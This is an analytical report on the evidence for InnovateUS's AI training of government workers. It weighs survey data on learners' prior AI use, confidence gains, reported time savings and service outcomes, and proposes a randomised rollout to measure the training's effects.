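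InnovateUS has probably met the target it set with Google.org's first grant, which was to train 50,000 state workers in three years. Indiana and Ohio alone have 57,000 learners. Many of those may be local staff, but several other states have also taken part. Progress on the 2,000 planned Google Career Certificates was slower at first, with just over 300 scholarships reported in 2024.

Better figures should not be hard to produce, since Ohio already separates people who have finished the course from those still taking it, and state staff from county staff. InnovateUS could publish the same breakdown for every large partner, counting AI courses separately and each person only once.

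## What the training is said to achieve and what the evidence shows

Even an accurate count of learners would not show whether the training works. When The GovLab launched the Observatory, it set out the hypothesis behind InnovateUS that investing in public servants' skills can measurably improve how governments perform and, ultimately, what residents get from them. For that to happen, learners have to gain knowledge and confidence, then use AI more or better in their jobs, and in turn save their agencies time or help them in some other way. Each step needs its own evidence, and the Observatory's first results are mostly about confidence.

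### The Observatory's first report

The Observatory published *From Curiosity to Capability* on 20 October 2026. The report draws on the pre-course and post-course surveys, which The GovLab says came from introductory courses, so the results are a poor guide to the longer courses for lawyers or the one for purchasing staff.

This is InnovateUS's study of its own programme. Rainie and Porumbescu work at outside universities, but in their post for Reboot Democracy they referred to InnovateUS as "we", and InnovateUS advertised Rainie as the speaker at one of its November workshops. They were candid about how much they still don't know, but an evaluation by people with no stake in the programme would be stronger evidence.

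### How much AI experience learners had

According to Blake, 51 per cent of respondents had never used generative AI before their first course, and another 14 per cent had tried it but never at work, leaving about 35 per cent who had used it in their jobs. *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026), from Porumbescu's own policy lab, gives a consistent figure of nearly two-thirds with no workplace experience.

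Blake's article opens by applying the 51 per cent figure to American government workers in general, though it later says that the sample was voluntary and unrepresentative. The opening claim goes too far, because people who sign up for an introductory AI course may know less about AI than their colleagues, or be more enthusiastic about it.

Surveys of the wider workforce offer a rough check. Semafor's *More employees are using AI, survey finds* reported that Gallup had polled public employees about AI. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) described a later study of all employees that Gallup worked on. Oliver Giesecke of Stanford's Hoover Institution surveyed civil servants. The Census Bureau asked workers about 11 tasks, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). The highest figure comes from a ten-country poll sponsored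 by Google and reported in ITIF's *Over 70 Percent of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026).

| Who answered | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnovateUS learners, June 2024 to May 2026 | Generative AI at work, before the course | About 35% | Calculated from Blake |
| US public employees, late 2025 | AI at least a few times a year | 43% | Semafor |
| US public employees, late 2025 | AI frequently | 21% | Semafor |
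| US civil servants | Generative AI for work tasks | 25% | Hoover Institution |
| US workers, March 2026 | AI for at least one of 11 work tasks | About 55% | Route Fifty |
| US employees, published October 2026 | AI at least weekly | 28% | Chalfant |
| Public servants in ten countries | AI | Over 70% | ITIF |

Much of the variation between these figures comes from differences in the survey questions. Gallup's figure for public employees halves when it counts only frequent users. Its broader measure rose from 28 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to 43 per cent at the end of 2025. The Observatory collected its surveys over much the same period, so 35 per cent is close to the expected figure for ordinary public employees. The comparison is approximate because Gallup asked about AI of every kind, but it does not suggest that InnovateUS attracts mainly novices or mainly enthusiasts.

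Among learners who did not use generative AI, 28 per cent said it did not apply to their role, 23 per cent did not know how to use it and 19 per cent were unsure whether they were allowed to. Blake attributes this to gaps in awareness, skill and governance rather than the cultural resistance people often assume. This explanation assumes that the 28 per cent are wrong about their own jobs. Some probably are, since McCue reports that the less experienced learners knew of few uses beyond writing reports and summarising files. But a prison officer or a bus mechanic may have judged correctly that a chatbot would be little use to them. Gallup found that differences in AI use often reflect the type of job, especially whether someone can do it remotely.

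The 19 per cent who were unsure about permission need an answer from their employer, which a local module like Ohio's can give.

Staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, described different obstacles. Asked what kept them from using AI more effectively, 47.5 per cent named a lack of time to learn or experiment, 34.3 per cent concerns about accuracy and 23.8 per cent concerns about security or sensitive data, according to OPM's *Use, Sentiment, Impact*. Only 1.4 per cent said a supervisor discouraged them. The agency concluded that it should build AI into the systems people already work in. Employees like these might benefit more from a few free hours to learn and experiment than from another course.

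### Whether learners gain confidence

The GovLab calls the gains in reported knowledge and confidence "encouraging", and Blake says beginners in particular found it easier to imagine practical uses after a course. Blake gives no figure for the gain.

Before New York State's pilot, which combined the InnovateUS course with the AI Pro chatbot, 41 per cent of participants had never used generative AI and 87 per cent had received no training in it. By the end, overall confidence had increased by 36 per cent, according to Government Technology. That figure is hard to interpret without the scale. It could mean, for example, that the average rating rose from 2.5 to 3.4 out of 5, or that the share of confident employees rose from 50 to 68 per cent.

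Learners also answered far fewer of the Observatory's surveys after courses than before, so more than 39,000 pre-course responses have no matching post-course response. If the report compared the averages for everyone who answered before and everyone who answered after, the result could mislead.

Average confidence can rise after a course that taught nobody anything, if the less confident people drop out. Suppose 100 people rate their confidence out of ten beforehand. The 63 who will finish rate themselves 6 and the 37 who will drop out rate themselves 4, so the average is 5.26. If the finishers still rate themselves 6 afterwards and the dropouts don't answer, the average rises by 0.74. The ratings are invented, but 63 to 37 is about the ratio of finishers to dropouts in the Observatory's data. The average can also fall without anyone becoming less confident. If the 37 leave because they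 already know the material and rate themselves 8, the average falls from 6.74 to 6.

The remedy is to compare each finisher's answers from before and after the training. The GovLab promised "matched pre- and post-training assessments" when it launched the Observatory, but neither Blake nor McCue mentions whether the first report used them. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Observatory of Public Sector AI*, describes the data as anonymised, but a random code can link two surveys without revealing who filled them in.

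Even with matched answers, the study would lack a comparison group of people who had not taken the course. This matters less for a short course. If someone feels more confident 35 minutes after starting a lesson, the lesson is probably part of the reason, since little else happened in between. The lack of a comparison group matters much more for New York's pilot, where participants also had a new tool to practise with and colleagues to learn from. Any increase in confidence that the course does cause may also fade within weeks.

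People who choose a course are likely to be more receptive than people whose employer requires it, so volunteers' results may not hold for everyone else. The District of Columbia announced its requirement in February 2026, about three months before the survey period ended, so the Observatory's data may also include some people who took the course because they had to. Reporting their results separately would show whether compulsory training works as well as voluntary training.

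Learners' praise is weaker evidence, because a programme naturally publishes favourable comments. The GovLab's *Reboot Weekly* carries testimonials, including one from a learner who had picked up practical skills in writing prompts and reducing risk. These show only that some people valued the course.

More confidence isn't always an improvement. An employee who trusts whatever a chatbot writes should trust it less after a course on responsible use. Someone else might rate their own ability lower after discovering how much there is to check. The Observatory's plan to measure technical proficiency and ethical reasoning is therefore more promising than another question about confidence, provided that learners have to demonstrate these skills and not just rate themselves.

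### Whether they use AI more, or better

The Observatory's report measures intended use, not lasting use, and Blake says the report acknowledges this. Many people leave a training session intending to change how they work, but don't follow through once they return to their usual workload.

On a registration form for its spring workshops, InnovateUS asks whether people use the practices they are about to learn, with answers ranging from "Yes, regularly" to "No, and I do not plan to". If it asked the same people again a few months after a course, it could see whose answers had changed. The GovLab said at the Observatory's launch that it planned follow-ups after three to six months, to find out whether skills last and spread to colleagues.

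A follow-up would need a comparison group, however, because AI use is rising anyway. AI use among public employees, as measured by Gallup, rose by 15 percentage points in about a year and a half. If use among InnovateUS learners rose from 35 to 50 per cent over the same period, it would only match the rise across the public sector. Gallup also points out that generative AI tools are cheap and easy to get, and need little specialised training. Many learners would probably have started using them without a course.

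Matching trained and untrained people by job title would not be enough to make the comparison fair. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) used a nationally representative survey to measure AI use by occupation and task. They found that workers in many occupations use generative AI, but that in most of those occupations fewer than half do. Two budget analysts with similar duties can therefore differ a great deal in their interest in AI, and the more interested one is more likely to sign up for training.

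Colorado has better information about what people did with AI, though it comes from a pilot that combined training with a tool. The state worked with InnovateUS to adapt the main course, adding an introductory video from the governor and an attestation for staff, according to InnovateUS's *Implementing responsible AI in government*. It then analysed more than 2,000 use cases from a 90-day trial. A record of actual uses is better evidence than a statement of intent, but it can't show how many of those uses would have happened without the course.

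It also can't show whether the work was any good, and more use of AI may mean more mistakes like those of the child protection worker in Victoria. Rainie and Porumbescu present that case as an example of what can happen when governments fail to train people. It shows that the danger is real, but not that a course would have prevented the harm. That would take evidence that trained workers make such mistakes less often than untrained ones with the same tools. A secure tool, a clear ban on using chatbots for court reports or a more careful supervisor might also have helped.

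### Whether agencies save time

Pennsylvania trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT responsibly, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it, according to Reboot Democracy. They used it for drafting, research and summarising dense documents. Rainie and Porumbescu cite this as an example of the benefits that trained workers report, but they credit the training to Pennsylvania and do not attribute the saving to InnovateUS's course.

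McCue's summary omits the words "on the days they used it", so the 95 minutes could be mistaken for a saving on every working day. That would overstate the saving for everyone except daily users. An employee who used ChatGPT on one day in a five-day week would save 95 minutes that week, or an average of 19 minutes a day. With two days of use, the average would be 38 minutes.

The figure is also the employees' own estimate. They had to guess how long each task would have taken without ChatGPT, which is difficult for work as varied as research, and they may or may not have subtracted the time they spent checking and correcting the output. In the rent notice example, a careless employee saves more time than a responsible one by skipping the line-by-line comparison with the original.

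Even a perfect measurement would not separate the effect of the training from that of the tool, because the pilot group had both. ChatGPT might save an untrained person 90 minutes, with the training adding five. Or untrained people might save nothing because they give up after a few bad answers. Pennsylvania would have needed a similar group with ChatGPT and no training to distinguish these possibilities.

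New York's results have the same limitation. Three-quarters of participants in its pilot reported saving time, according to Government Technology. Blake also cites a Stanford and MIT study of customer-support workers, in which one group resolved up to 30 per cent more issues an hour and less experienced staff tended to gain most. That is encouraging for a programme with so many beginners. But the study concerns AI tools rather than training, and answering customers' questions is more repetitive than much government work.

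New Jersey's count of employees who had used the NJ AI Assistant is even weaker evidence. Someone who tried the assistant once counts the same as someone who relies on it every day, and the total doesn't measure time. The state also told employees to begin the course before using the assistant, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of the course from those of the assistant.

Saving employees time doesn't automatically benefit the agency. An analyst may finish a memo an hour early, but if the case then waits for a manager's signature, the resident will not notice any difference. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of the private sector that Blake cites, 80 per cent of respondents said AI had improved their personal productivity, but only 37 per cent reported a positive effect on their organisation's earnings. In ITIF's poll of public servants, over 70 per cent used AI but only 18 per cent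 thought governments were using it effectively, which suggests a similar gap in government.

### Whether residents get better services

A figure from New Jersey comes closer to what residents experience. BriefGlance's *US States Embrace AI, But Report Warns of Long Road* (2026) attributes "35% faster responses" at the state's Department of Labor to plain-language emails written with AI's help. This could mean that the department answered residents sooner, or that residents replied sooner because they understood the emails. Either would be an improvement, and the main course does teach rewriting text in plain language. But BriefGlance does not mention whether the people who wrote the emails had taken the course, and a good human editor might have achieved the same result.

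The figure also needs checking against the department's own records. The same article reports a 50 per cent increase in resolved calls at the "Division of Taxation" in Texas. The state comptroller collects taxes in Texas, while New Jersey has a Division of Taxation, so BriefGlance may have named the wrong state.

Most states may not yet be able to provide better evidence. Code for America's *Government AI Landscape Assessment* (2026) found that states were progressing quickly on rules and experiments but were slower to expand their use of AI and measure its impact. An agency that doesn't know how long it took to process a claim before its staff had AI will struggle to show that training them sped up processing.

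InnovateUS does not claim to have settled what effect its training has. Rainie and Porumbescu ask whether the AI tool an agency buys changes how a caseworker or budget analyst does the job, and whether learning to summarise and do research with AI leads to better outcomes for residents. The GovLab describes the effect on services and on trust in government as the "next challenge". At its launch, the Observatory planned to collect learners' own reports of improvements in their work, which it could later pair with agencies' performance data. InnovateUS has also made measuring AI's impact a theme of its autumn 2026 workshops.

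### A fairer test

A large partner could answer several of these questions with little extra effort, because it can't train everyone on the same day. If New York, for example, invited offices to the training in random order, it could compare those that had started with those still waiting, and no office would wait more than a few months. All the offices would need to have the same AI tools throughout. The test couldn't use AI Pro, because New York requires training at agencies that choose it, but a government whose staff already have a chatbot in their office software could easily run such a test.

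Both groups could then rewrite the same public notice and answer the same invented letter from a resident. Researchers would record how long each person took, including time spent checking, how many errors got through and whether anyone pasted private details into the wrong tool. Repeating the exercise three months later would show whether the habits had lasted. To measure effects on residents, researchers could compare processing times, mistakes and complaints between the two sets of offices. A 35-minute course might have effects too small to detect in those records, but the exercise could still show whether learners had got better at catching a wrong deadline.
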